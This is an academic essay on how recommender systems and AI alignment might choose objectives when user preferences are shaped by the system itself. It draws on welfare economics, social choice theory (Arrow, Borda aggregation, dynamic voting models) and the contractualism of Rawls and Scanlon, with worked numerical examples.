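The obvious fix is to keep preferences as the standard and get better evidence of them, by asking people or by watching what they do over a longer period. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the platform should rely less on engagement.

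Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers ordinarily vary.

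| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's engagement ranking doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. That is fair for political tweets, where users clearly liked the ranking less, but a little strong for the feed as a whole, because users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. Internal tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on Twitter, so their behavior favored it even though their stated preferences on politics did not.

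The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Anyone who thinks stated preferences should settle the matter has to accept this result too. Milli and colleagues got a less hostile feed, without more exposure to the reader's own side, by breaking ties against hostile tweets. That rule seems sensible, but the users hadn't asked for it.

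The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it had been selected by engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The study also covered only one moment. Over the years, the engagement ranking influences whom people follow, so it had partly shaped even the chronological feed used for comparison.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys like this to ask users about individual items, and engineers train models to predict how other users would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The results also depend on which question the platform chooses, because people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. Cunningham and colleagues note a claim by former Facebook employees that the company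 chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the company used the survey partly to show that users supported a judgement it had already made.

Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, avoids the wording problem, and longer tests catch some mistakes that shorter ones miss. Facebook removed several quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube marked down "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

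Retention is a coarse measure of satisfaction. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user with an expected utility of 1 returns just as reliably as one with an expected utility of 10, because both gain more by returning than by staying away. Asking users how satisfied they are overall would be more direct, but most ranking changes change their answers too little for even a large experiment to detect. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

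### When the preference itself moves

All of these repairs depend on users having preferences that better evidence could uncover. Khosrowi and Beck doubt that recommender researchers are entitled to assume this. They argue that the usual defence relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted, and they question whether recommenders have any genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. They propose a research programme across several disciplines to give recommenders a sound basis in welfare theory, rather than concluding that welfare is the wrong aim.

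Their challenge can be put in terms of a method that economists use to recover "true" preferences from inconsistent choices. Write x for an option and f for the context in which someone chooses. Then:

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f)

U is the ranking that a user's choices reveal, V is her true preference, and b is the bias that the context adds. An economist who knows enough about the bias can subtract it from U to recover V. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly treat the reflective system as the real user and the impulsive system as interference. The method works only if V does not depend on the feed, f. If a year on a feed changes a user's reflective preferences, her true preference is V(x, f), and subtracting the bias gives different answers for users of feed A and users of feed B.

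There may also be no precise V to recover. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth, argues that economists commit a fallacy when they reason that because people ought to have precise preferences, their true welfare can be measured precisely. Someone who is vaguely fond of both jazz and folk might be more rational if she settled on a ranking, but that doesn't mean she already has one.

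Some philosophers would instead judge a preference by how well it fits the person's other attitudes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* gives the example of Simon, who always takes cake at the work cafeteria but, when training for a marathon, regrets it and says he prefers fruit. The preference for fruit fits better with his regret and his plans, so it is the better guide to his welfare. One could judge a taste acquired from a feed in the same way, provided the feed had not also changed the person's plans and regrets.

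The article, which is about environmental policy, argues that this method works for small interventions but fails for large ones, which also change people's other attitudes. A feed can be a small intervention, as when it moves one post up the page, or a large one, since ten years of daily use might change what someone regrets. For large interventions, the article proposes treating preferences as strong but imprecise evidence of welfare and adding other kinds of evidence. If users' preferences can't rank feed A against feed B, the other evidence would be used to compare them. This is a substantial concession, because the original defence was supposed to make an outside standard unnecessary.

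### Stable tastes under changing ones

A more ambitious reply denies that V ever moves. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made the case in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), where they compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are there every year and are the same for everyone. On their account, people don't ultimately want concerts or records. They want things like music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time, purchases and skill:

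M = M(t, S)

M is the appreciation a listener gets, t is the time she spends, and S is her "consumption capital", the stock of knowledge and experience she has from past listening. Suppose an hour of jazz and an hour of folk each used to give her one unit of appreciation. After a year of jazz, she hears things she used to miss, and an hour of it now gives her three. She switches from folk to jazz because jazz gives her more appreciation per hour. She values a unit of appreciation exactly as before, even though her tastes seem to have changed. Stigler and Becker explain harmful addiction in a similar way. Past heroin use reduces a person's stock, so he needs more of the drug for the same euphoria.

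If they are right, users of feed A and feed B want the same underlying things and have learned to get them from different material. A company could then, in principle, judge both feeds by the same standard, which is how much of those things each one gives people.

Stigler and Becker's assumption that tastes stay fixed is hard to test, because nobody observes a person's stock of consumption capital directly. They didn't claim to prove the assumption, and thought economists should judge it by how much behaviour it helps to explain. But if a listener plays more jazz, an economist can say her capital has grown, and if she gets sick of it after 40 tracks, the economist can say some other stock, perhaps of novelty, has run down. An economist who may add stocks after seeing the data can fit any usage log, so no log could refute the theory.

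The theory becomes testable if researchers measure the stock separately, for example by testing how well people follow jazz. Listeners with the same skill, information and costs should then rank jazz and folk alike, and if they don't, that counts against a shared taste. The timing of changes is also evidence, because skills build up slowly and aren't lost suddenly. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* describes a hypothetical buyer who weighs possible losses from an energy-efficient appliance twice as heavily as gains, but weighs them equally once a mandate makes the appliance the new normal. Imposing and lifting the mandate could switch his preference back and forth. The article uses the case to show that not every change in preference is a change in belief. Explaining the case as a change in skill would be just as hard.

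For feeds, one could take people who had spent a year on feed A or feed B and teach each group to follow the other's material. If their rankings converged, Stigler and Becker would look right about this case. If the groups still disagreed once they understood both feeds equally well, their tastes would seem to have parted. (The test isn't clean, because lessons in jazz might change someone's taste for it as well as her skill.)

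Even if Stigler and Becker's theory held up, it wouldn't help a platform much. Tastes that everyone shares have to be very general, such as a taste for enjoyment or distinction, and many different feeds could satisfy them. The listener in their theory also builds up her own capital, taking account of how it will affect her later. On a feed, the platform largely chooses what a user gets practice in, and she may not know where it leads, so her staying isn't good evidence that she would have chosen that path. To compare feeds, the company would also need a common scale of enjoyment, which clicks can't provide.

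## Social choice: combining the preferences of many people

A platform trains one recommender for millions of people who want different things from it. Personalisation can give a jazz fan and a folk fan different playlists, but the recommender uses the same objective function to choose both. X, for example, puts the same weight on a reply for people who enjoy arguments as for people who dread them, and a weight that suits one group won't suit the other.

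Users also share the supply of content. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) begins with an imaginary recommender that knows everyone's tastes perfectly. With a fixed catalogue, it can match each user to the best item without considering anyone else. But creators choose what to make, and some give up if their audience is too small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a puppeteer needs 15 viewers a week to carry on and has only ten fans. Each fan gets 10 points of enjoyment from her show and would get 2 from whatever replaced it. The platform can keep her going by showing it to five other people, who would each enjoy their usual choice one point more. The fans gain 80 points in total and the others lose 5. Even though the platform knows what each person wants, it still has to decide whether the fans' gain justifies the others' loss.

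Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining many people's preferences. Most of it assumes that people already have their preferences when someone applies a rule. This assumption may not hold for a feed, which can change what its users want.

### Sums, rankings and Arrow's theorem

Write Uᵢ(x) for the score that member i of a group gives to option x. A preference profile, U, lists every member's scores at one time. A social welfare function takes a profile and returns a ranking of the options for the group as a whole. (A social choice function returns only the winner.)

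The best-known requirement on such a function is the Pareto condition. If every member scores x above y, the group ranking must put x above y. One function that meets it is utilitarian summation, which ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x) ≥ U₁(y) + U₂(y) + … + Uₙ(y)

By this rule the platform should keep the puppeteer going. Boutilier and colleagues describe two alternatives. A maxmin rule picks whatever is best for the worst-off person, which can leave many others much worse off. A regret constraint limits how much any one person may lose compared with a baseline policy. With a limit of half a point, the platform could not keep the puppeteer going.

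Adding up people's scores requires a point for one person to be worth the same as a point for another. Using only rankings avoids this requirement, but majority voting on rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks jazz above folk above blues, Ben ranks folk above blues above jazz, and Cal ranks blues above jazz above folk. Two of the three prefer jazz to folk, two prefer folk to blues, and two prefer blues to jazz, so each genre loses to another by majority vote.

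The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule avoids all problems of this kind. With three or more options, no rule based only on individual rankings can simultaneously give a consistent group ranking for every profile, satisfy the Pareto condition, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one member a dictator. Boutilier and colleagues take this to mean that any rule short of dictatorship will do something unreasonable for some profile, not that combining preferences is hopeless. A designer therefore can't defend a rule by claiming that it meets every reasonable condition.

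### Why choose a rule openly

Boutilier and colleagues argue that designers should write down a social choice function for their recommender, because this forces them to state which tradeoffs they would accept instead of leaving these to chance. Designers who build a recommender that only matches each user to the best available item are still implicitly making a decision about the puppeteer.

Developers of chat assistants, for example, usually combine people's preferences using a rule that nobody chose. They fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons of answers, even when people disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this amounts to a voting rule. Given unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random rater prefers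 the answer to a random alternative.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank answer A above B above C, and the other 40 rank B above C above A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so it scores 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70% and wins, although most raters prefer A. If developers had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Adding C makes B the winner, even though nobody prefers C to B. Adding paraphrases of C would widen B's lead, and because developers sample the candidate answers from a model, the number of paraphrases is largely a matter of chance. One argument for picking B is that it is nobody's last choice, but if that is the reason for the rule, whoever chooses the rule should have to state it.

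Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) give an example of a deliberate choice in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They start from a weighted sum of people's utilities and defend it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences over gambles meet the usual standards of rationality, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group must be maximising such a sum. They also add floors, which stop the system from raising the total by pushing any one person's welfare below a set level.

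They tested this on choices that 2,387 people made between pairs of chatbot answers. Under both the plain sum and pooled feedback, some people did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. A platform could at least use these results to debate where to set the floor.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, with its stakeholders as the voters. It does not count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder, and it compares systems that ignore everyone's input to an extreme form of dictatorship.

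All of this is useful when a group's preferences don't change. Wojtowicz and colleagues give each person one fixed set of preferences, and Boutilier and colleagues assume fixed tastes in their simplest model. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) describes how social choice normally applies a rule once to preferences that nobody has influenced. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticize most research on aligning AI with human preferences for the same reason, and argue that the field should govern how systems change preferences over time.

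### When the decision changes the voters

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, included changes in people's preferences in their model of social choice. Their main example is MoveOn, an American campaigning organisation with millions of members. Each time MoveOn takes up a cause, its members' views shift, and this should affect which cause it takes up next.

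One model is a Markov decision process in which the state is the whole preference profile, meaning every member's ranking of the options. Each action chooses one option for everybody. Each member's next ranking is then random, with probabilities that depend on their current ranking and the option chosen. A policy therefore picks an option for each profile, as a social choice function does, so any condition that theorists have proposed for voting rules can also be applied to policies.

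The number of profiles grows very quickly. Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so ten members can produce 6¹⁰ profiles, about 60 million. But if all ten respond to events in the same way, only the number of members holding each ranking matters, which leaves 3,003 cases. Parkes and Procaccia use such symmetries to compute, in a reasonable time, the best policy that satisfies conditions like Pareto, provided there are few options and few types of member.

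Parkes and Procaccia's model leaves open what "best" means, because the designer supplies the reward. The designer might want to build consensus or have a favourite. In a longer version of the paper, they apply the model to a recommender whose designer wants to push a particular product but must respect users' ratings.

Rewarding consensus can favour changing people's preferences. In *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, Boutilier and Procaccia (2012) study a model in which the reward in each round is the number of voters whose favourite wins, and voters may then switch to favouring the winner. In the simplest case, they all do so by the next round. Suppose 40 of 100 voters favour A, 35 favour B and 25 favour C. If A wins, the reward is 40 in the first round and 100 in every later one. If B wins, it is 35 and then 100. A is better by only 5 points in total, and over many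 rounds most of the reward comes from converted voters in either case. Boutilier and Procaccia use the model to explain why certain voting rules make sense, and don't propose running an organisation this way. They also warn that any practical use would require knowing how real people's preferences would respond, which may be impossible to find out.

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, try to derive the reward from principles instead of leaving it to the designer. Write R(U, x) for the reward for choosing x when the profile is U. Within each profile, the rewards put the options in order, and Kulkarni and Neth impose four axioms on that order:

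- **Pareto**: if everyone scores x above y, x gets the higher reward.
- **Independence**: the order of x and y depends only on people's scores for x and y.
- **Invariance**: the order stays the same if each person's scores shift by a constant, which may differ between people, or if everyone's scores are multiplied by the same positive number.
- **Anonymity**: the order stays the same if people swap scores with each other.

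Adapting a theorem from 1977 by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, they prove that these axioms hold exactly when, within every profile, the reward orders options by the sum of people's scores. For decisions over time, they add up the rewards and discount later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one period later, and so on.

### May a system choose what nobody wants?

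Suppose a recommender picks the music for a café, and everyone on the staff scores folk at 3 and jazz at 2. If it plays folk, their tastes stay as they are. If it plays jazz for one period, then from the next period on they all score jazz at 5 and folk at 1. Because the staff always agree, we can use the score per person instead of the sum. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

folk for ever: 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30

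jazz for ever: 2 + 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 2 + 45 = 47

The discounted sum is higher for jazz, although every member of staff would rather hear folk. This holds whenever γ is above 1/3, so the planner doesn't have to be unusually patient.

Parkes and Procaccia hold that if all members prefer one option to another at any point, the organisation shouldn't choose the one they like less. In the longer version of their paper, they call this rule self-evidently desirable and say that MoveOn's members would be outraged if the organisation broke it. Kulkarni and Neth disagree. They accept the Pareto condition for the reward at each step but not for the policy. They say it may be compelling for a series of votes but not when the aim is long-run welfare, because an option that everyone dislikes now may lead to a much better future.

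The two pairs disagree partly because they interpret the reward differently. Parkes and Procaccia treat it as the designer's, and the Pareto condition protects members from a designer who may not care what they want. Kulkarni and Neth treat the reward as already representing the members' welfare, so the condition can only make that welfare harder to improve. A recommender trained on engagement looks more like the first case. But a rule that never allows something unpopular for the sake of a later benefit would rule out a lot of worthwhile education.

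The condition also protects people from having their tastes changed less than it appears to. If one barista prefers a blend of jazz and folk to plain folk, the staff are no longer unanimous, so the condition allows the recommender to play the blend. If a month of the blend leads everyone to prefer jazz, the recommender may then play jazz as well. It has replaced the staff's tastes without ever choosing anything that everyone disliked at the time.

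Part of the trouble is that both models score single options, not whole futures. The staff prefer folk for the next hour, but nobody has asked whether they want to become jazz lovers. A Pareto condition on whole futures, including changes in taste, would take those meta-preferences into account. Kulkarni and Neth's argument gives no reason to reject that condition, because the people in their example rank only the next option.

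### Do the axioms favour jazz?

Kulkarni and Neth's result does not support the 47, because its axioms do not support comparing a score given before a change of taste with one given after it. The sum over people does follow from the axioms, and the sum over time is standard.

To see this, deduct 3 from every reward once the staff's tastes have changed.

| | Reward for folk | Reward for jazz |
|---|---|---|
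| Original tastes | 3 | 2 |
| Changed tastes | 1 | 5 |
| Changed tastes, with 3 deducted | −2 | 2 |

After the deduction, jazz still beats folk by 4 points among people with the changed tastes. All four axioms still hold, because they only constrain the order of options within a profile. Independence, invariance and anonymity do mention pairs of profiles, but they require only that the options come in the same order in both. None of them limits how high the rewards in one profile are compared with those in another. We could add any constant to all the rewards in a profile, and a different constant in the next profile, without breaking an axiom. With the deduction, the total for jazz is

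2 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 + 18 = 20

and folk wins by 30 to 20. Any deduction above 17/9, or about 1.9, is enough to reverse the choice.

Kulkarni and Neth's theorem seems to exclude this, because it also claims that ordering options by their sum within each profile is equivalent to having one increasing function f that turns the sum into the reward in every profile. The proof in their appendix establishes only the order within each profile. The café is a counterexample to the equivalence. With the deduction, a sum of 3 under the original tastes earns a reward of 3, while a sum of 5 under the changed tastes earns a reward of 2. No increasing function can give the larger sum the smaller reward, yet these rewards satisfy every axiom. Kulkarni and Neth's later result about which policies are best relies on the same claimed equivalence.

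Even if we accept the single function, it doesn't have to favour jazz, because the definition allows any increasing f. For example, a planner who thinks it matters far more to avoid music people find dull than to delight them might choose f(2) = 0, f(3) = 10 and f(5) = 11. Folk then totals 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while jazz totals 0 + 0.9 × 11/(1 − 0.9) = 99. The result of 47 against 30 requires adding up the scores themselves, which assumes that a point is worth the same before and after the change.

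The invariance axiom makes this assumption harder to defend. A natural reason to accept the axiom is that nobody can observe where the zero lies on another person's scale, so an order that depended on it would be arbitrary. But whether jazz beats folk over time depends on where the zero lies. Under the axiom, lowering everyone's scores by 3 should make no difference, but here it changes the decision. Someone who accepts invariance for this reason can't treat the 47 as a fact about the staff's welfare.

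This doesn't make 20 the right answer. The deduction was arbitrary, but leaving it out without a reason would be just as arbitrary. Scoring all the jazz with the staff's original tastes, at 2 a period, also happens to give 20, so choosing between 47 and 20 here is close to choosing which of a person's successive selves should count. A maxmin rule wouldn't help, because the staff agree with each other at every moment, so the worst-off person has the same totals as the average one.

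### What a standard from outside would allow

Suppose a company had independent reason to think that a point after the change is worth the same as a point before it, perhaps from a good measure of how much people enjoy music. Social choice would then be useful, because people in real groups don't all change in the same way. Suppose the café has ten staff, nine of whom come to love jazz as before. The tenth starts with the same scores, but he comes to hate jazz once it starts playing and scores it at 0 from the second period on.

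| | Folk for ever | Jazz for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 30 | 47 |
| The tenth | 30 | 2 |
| Sum for all ten | 300 | 425 |

Summation favours jazz, while maxmin and a floor of 10 on each person's total favour folk. The usual arguments for and against these rules apply once every number in the table means the same thing.

The standard doesn't always have to be exact. With the original staff, who all come to love jazz, a company that was sure the right deduction was less than 1 could choose jazz without settling on a figure. If it knew only that the deduction was between 0 and 4, it would at least know that it had to find out whether the deduction was less than 1. If people with the old tastes and people with the new ones both preferred the same feed, that would be a reason to choose it, even without a common scale. There is no such agreement about the two feeds that each lead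 their own users to prefer them.

A company might try to set the standard by social choice too, letting its staff vote on the deduction. It would have to decide who should vote, and the result could also depend on when they vote. Staff who love folk may well want to discount tastes they don't yet have, but a year later, when they have grown fond of jazz, they may see no reason to.

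## Political philosophy: objectives that people could agree to

Some political philosophers ask what terms people would accept if they were suitably placed to judge, which would avoid having to decide when the café's staff should vote. On this view, an objective is justified if such people would accept it or, in another version, if nobody could reasonably reject it.

A hypothetical agreement differs from consent because nobody has actually agreed to anything. The usual reason for giving it weight is that it expresses limits on argument that most people already accept. For example, a rich man who opposes a tax only because he is rich hasn't given others a reason to oppose it. If we imagine him choosing a tax without knowing whether he is rich, he can't use that argument.

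### Choosing without knowing who you are

The best-known version of this idea comes from *A Theory of Justice* by the American philosopher John Rawls (1971, revised edition 1999). He imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, talents, psychological quirks or idea of a good life, but they do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Each tries to do as well as possible and takes no interest in how the others do. Rawls calls this the original position. Since nobody can tell how they differ from anyone else, they all find the same arguments convincing, and nobody can bargain for rules that favor them in particular.

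In Rawls's theory, people who don't know what they want from life can still choose based on their interest in primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of their own worth. These help with almost any plan of life, and people who turn out not to want the money can refuse it.

Rawls argues that these people would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off. The first principle has priority, so a society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains.

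Rawls designed his two principles of justice for a society's major institutions and warns that they may not work for private associations. He singles out these institutions because they affect people deeply and from birth, and he assumes that people generally enter other positions voluntarily. A platform where most of a town gets its news also has some of this deep effect on people, though they can quit it. Judging a feed by his method therefore seems safer than applying his principles to it directly.

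### One severe harm against many small gains

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test without a veil of ignorance, so people know who they are. A principle passes if nobody could reasonably reject it, given that everyone is looking for principles that others could accept too. Each person may object on their own behalf. We then compare the strongest individual objection to a principle with the strongest individual objection to its alternatives, without adding up different people's objections. In one of Scanlon's examples, a man called Jones is trapped in a television station and getting painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

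A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users and two possible objectives. Objective P makes the feed slightly more enjoyable for 999 of them than objective Q does, but it sends dieting videos to the other user, a woman with an eating disorder, who ends up in hospital. Objective Q doesn't send her those videos.

| | Objective P | Objective Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999 | 3 | 2 |
| The woman with an eating disorder | −500 | 2 |
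| Sum | 2,497 | 2,000 |

Summation favours P, but Scanlon's test favours Q, because the woman's objection to P is far stronger than anyone's objection to losing one point of enjoyment. The test would still favour Q with a million users instead of 999.

The veil of ignorance alone doesn't determine whether people would choose P or Q. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports weighted sums, also used a veil, and thought that a person behind it should assume an equal chance of being anyone. Such a person expects about 2.5 points from P and 2 from Q, and chooses P. Rawls doesn't let people treat outcomes as equally likely just because they lack information. A critic could reply that health statistics supply the odds, and that the people behind the veil should know them. Rawls also has an argument that doesn't depend on the odds. The people behind the veil agree to terms permanently, so they won't agree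 to terms that they would find very hard to keep. The woman would find it hard to go on accepting P from her hospital bed.

Users might still accept a small risk of serious harm in return for a benefit, as they do when they drive. This is a good argument when nobody can tell in advance who will suffer, but it is weaker for a recommender, because personalisation depends on telling users apart. If the platform can infer that the woman in Stray and colleagues' example has an eating disorder, the risk of continuing to send her the videos is no longer one she shares with the other users.

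Rawls also requires principles to be public, which would exclude an objective that works only while users don't know about it. For instance, a company might drive its users away if it announced that it favours videos that people find hard to stop watching.

Neither test helps much with ordinary choices. A person who doesn't know whether she will end up with the tastes that feed A or feed B would give her expects a rating of 8 either way, so she has no reason to reject either. The tests also don't determine whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 4. They exclude some objectives and leave a company free to choose among the rest.

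### Norms for a recommender's role

Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, use this tradition to reach more specific rules. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the aim should be fair principles for AI that people could endorse even though they disagree about morality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chat assistant should avoid harmful language. On this view, people's preferences are evidence about what the norms should be, and the system doesn't try to maximise them.

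If listeners, parents, musicians and a streaming company negotiated norms for a music app, they might agree that it must label paid placements, stop autoplay at night on children's accounts, and give new musicians some exposure. A news app would need different norms, for instance about accuracy. Within these limits, each company could pursue its own objective.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a single scale for ranking all consequences. Norms can also protect minorities. Copyright holders, for instance, might get a veto over an AI system that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that Scanlon's test could justify the veto. Where people can't agree and a system has little effect on anyone else, the researchers see no great loss in each person using a system with its own goals. Feeds only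 partly meet the condition of having little effect on others, because users depend on the same creators. For example, if enough people choose feeds that never show the puppeteer, her ten fans lose her too.

Role norms can also cover changes in what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant lets a user's values grow and change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. A recommender could follow a similar norm, though somebody would still have to decide which kinds of change are acceptable.

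Negotiated norms for recommenders could reflect what existing feeds have taught people to expect. Doctors and librarians can draw on long traditions when they ask what their role requires, but recommenders date only from the 1990s, and many people's idea of a good one comes from the systems they already use. Someone who has only known endless autoplay, for example, may think that a good music app never stops playing.

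### Bargaining assumes that preferences stay put

Negotiation is slow, and an AI system can't convene everyone it affects before each decision. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that it should instead approximate the agreement that people would reach. The group includes Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan. They define the ideal agreement, in one formal version, as the arrangement x with the largest product of gains:

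B(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is person i's gain from x compared with not cooperating at all. Finding the best x may cost too much, so the system chooses a method m, which leads it to an arrangement xₘ. It picks the method with the highest expected value of

B(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

where C is the cost of using the method. The cheapest method is to apply an existing rule. A more expensive one is to simulate a negotiation using models of the people affected, and the most expensive is to have them actually negotiate. A feed might use rules to rank posts and reserve real negotiation for a major redesign.

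Levine and colleagues assume that each person's gain is a gain in preference satisfaction or welfare. In the formula, the system may be uncertain about people's preferences, but its choice doesn't change them.

Suppose Dina and Raj share a speaker at work. If they can't agree on what to play, they get silence, which both score at 0. They can alternate between folk and jazz or play mostly jazz. After a few months of mostly jazz, Dina would come to like it.

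| | Alternating | Mostly jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Raj | 5 | 8 |
| Dina, original tastes | 5 | 2 |
| Product with Dina's original tastes | 25 | 16 |
| Dina, changed tastes | 4 | 6 |
| Product with Dina's changed tastes | 20 | 48 |

With Dina's original tastes, the best agreement is to alternate. If someone instead plays mostly jazz for a few months and then works out the best agreement using her new tastes, the result is to play mostly jazz. Bargaining therefore favors whatever has already changed her tastes, as satisfaction did with feeds A and B.

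Multiplying the scores, unlike adding them, doesn't require Dina's points and Raj's to be worth the same. Doubling all of Dina's scores would double the product for both options and leave their order unchanged. But this works only if her scores for both options come from the same tastes. Scoring alternation by her original tastes and jazz by the tastes it produces would compare 25 with 48, which again favours the option that changes her tastes.

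Levine and colleagues require an agreement to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. This would rule out a platform that tricked Dina into liking jazz, but not one where she simply grew fond of what she heard. They also see their system's ability to adapt to a changing social world as an advantage. In Dina's case, a system that kept updating its model of her would switch to mostly jazz once her tastes had changed.

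Much of their approach could still work with a different definition of the ideal. They list Scanlon's reasonable rejection standard as one alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards this standard, arguing that developers should be able to justify a system's goals to each person on grounds that none could reasonably reject. The standard doesn't have to take people's current preferences as given.

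### Rawls on wants that society creates

In section 41, on justice in political economy, Rawls calls it obvious that an economic system satisfies existing wants but is also "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future". He then raises the objection that if people choose principles to suit their aims, and existing institutions produced those aims, the principles can't provide an independent standard for judging the institutions.

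Rawls answers that people behind the veil can't base their choice on their particular aims, because they don't know them. They know only that they want primary goods. Whether a society has taught its members to love jazz or folk, they have the same reasons to want liberty and opportunity, so they would choose the same principles. Rawls contrasts this with utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most satisfaction. A utilitarian can compare different ways of forming people's desires, but the result may always depend on the desires they started with.

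The answer depends on what makes something a primary good. Suppose that after ten years on a feed, people no longer care about free speech or changing careers and want only the next video. The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* defined primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. If that is a claim about psychology, these users are evidence against it, and the feed has undermined the standard we would use to judge the feed. Rawls concedes in section 41 that his psychological premises could be wrong.

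In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls calls his earlier account of primary goods a serious weakness because it was unclear whether they rested on psychology alone or also on a moral ideal. He chooses the moral ideal and defines primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. On this definition, the users' indifference to free speech is not evidence that they don't need it.

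This keeps the feed from changing the standard. It also lets Rawls judge a society that shapes its members' wants, but only by relying on a moral view about what people are. He admits that his theory contains a partial ideal of the person. Someone who thinks a life of contented absorption is as good as any other could reject that ideal, and showing that most people share it wouldn't help if their institutions had taught it to them.

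The standard is also coarse when applied to feeds. Feeds A and B might leave their users with the same liberties, income and opportunities, in which case it can't rank one above the other. Rawls accepts such gaps and doesn't ask how much satisfaction people get from their primary goods, because he assumes that they can adjust their aims to their situation. That assumption is harder to defend when a platform's choices partly adjust those aims for them.

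People's interest in being able to revise their aims gives more guidance. Suppose users love feeds A and B equally, but users of A find it hard to stop using it or to imagine liking anything else, while users of B could easily change their minds. People behind the veil of ignorance would have a reason to prefer B, since they don't know which aims they might want to abandon. The company would need to measure how easily people can leave each feed as well as how much they enjoy it.

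### Engagement and the sense of justice

Rawls held that just institutions last only if citizens develop a sense of justice, a desire to follow fair rules because they are fair. Benton (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, argues that engagement ranking may erode this sense of justice. In Rawls's theory, children first learn to trust their parents, and later fellow members of groups such as schools and religious organisations. As adults, they extend this trust to citizens with different values when they see those citizens doing their part. Engagement ranking can amplify hateful, extremist and false posts, which lead people to distrust anyone outside their own group. People then have less reason to treat outsiders fairly, because they don't expect fairness in return.

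The argument is about a possible harm that user satisfaction would not reflect, but the size of that harm is uncertain. The engagement ranking that Milli and colleagues tested on Twitter made readers feel slightly worse about their political opponents, but this was an immediate reaction to a few tweets and may not amount to a lasting loss of trust. Benton also points out that deep distrust existed in the United States long before recommenders, and excludes viral posts that amuse people or bring them together.

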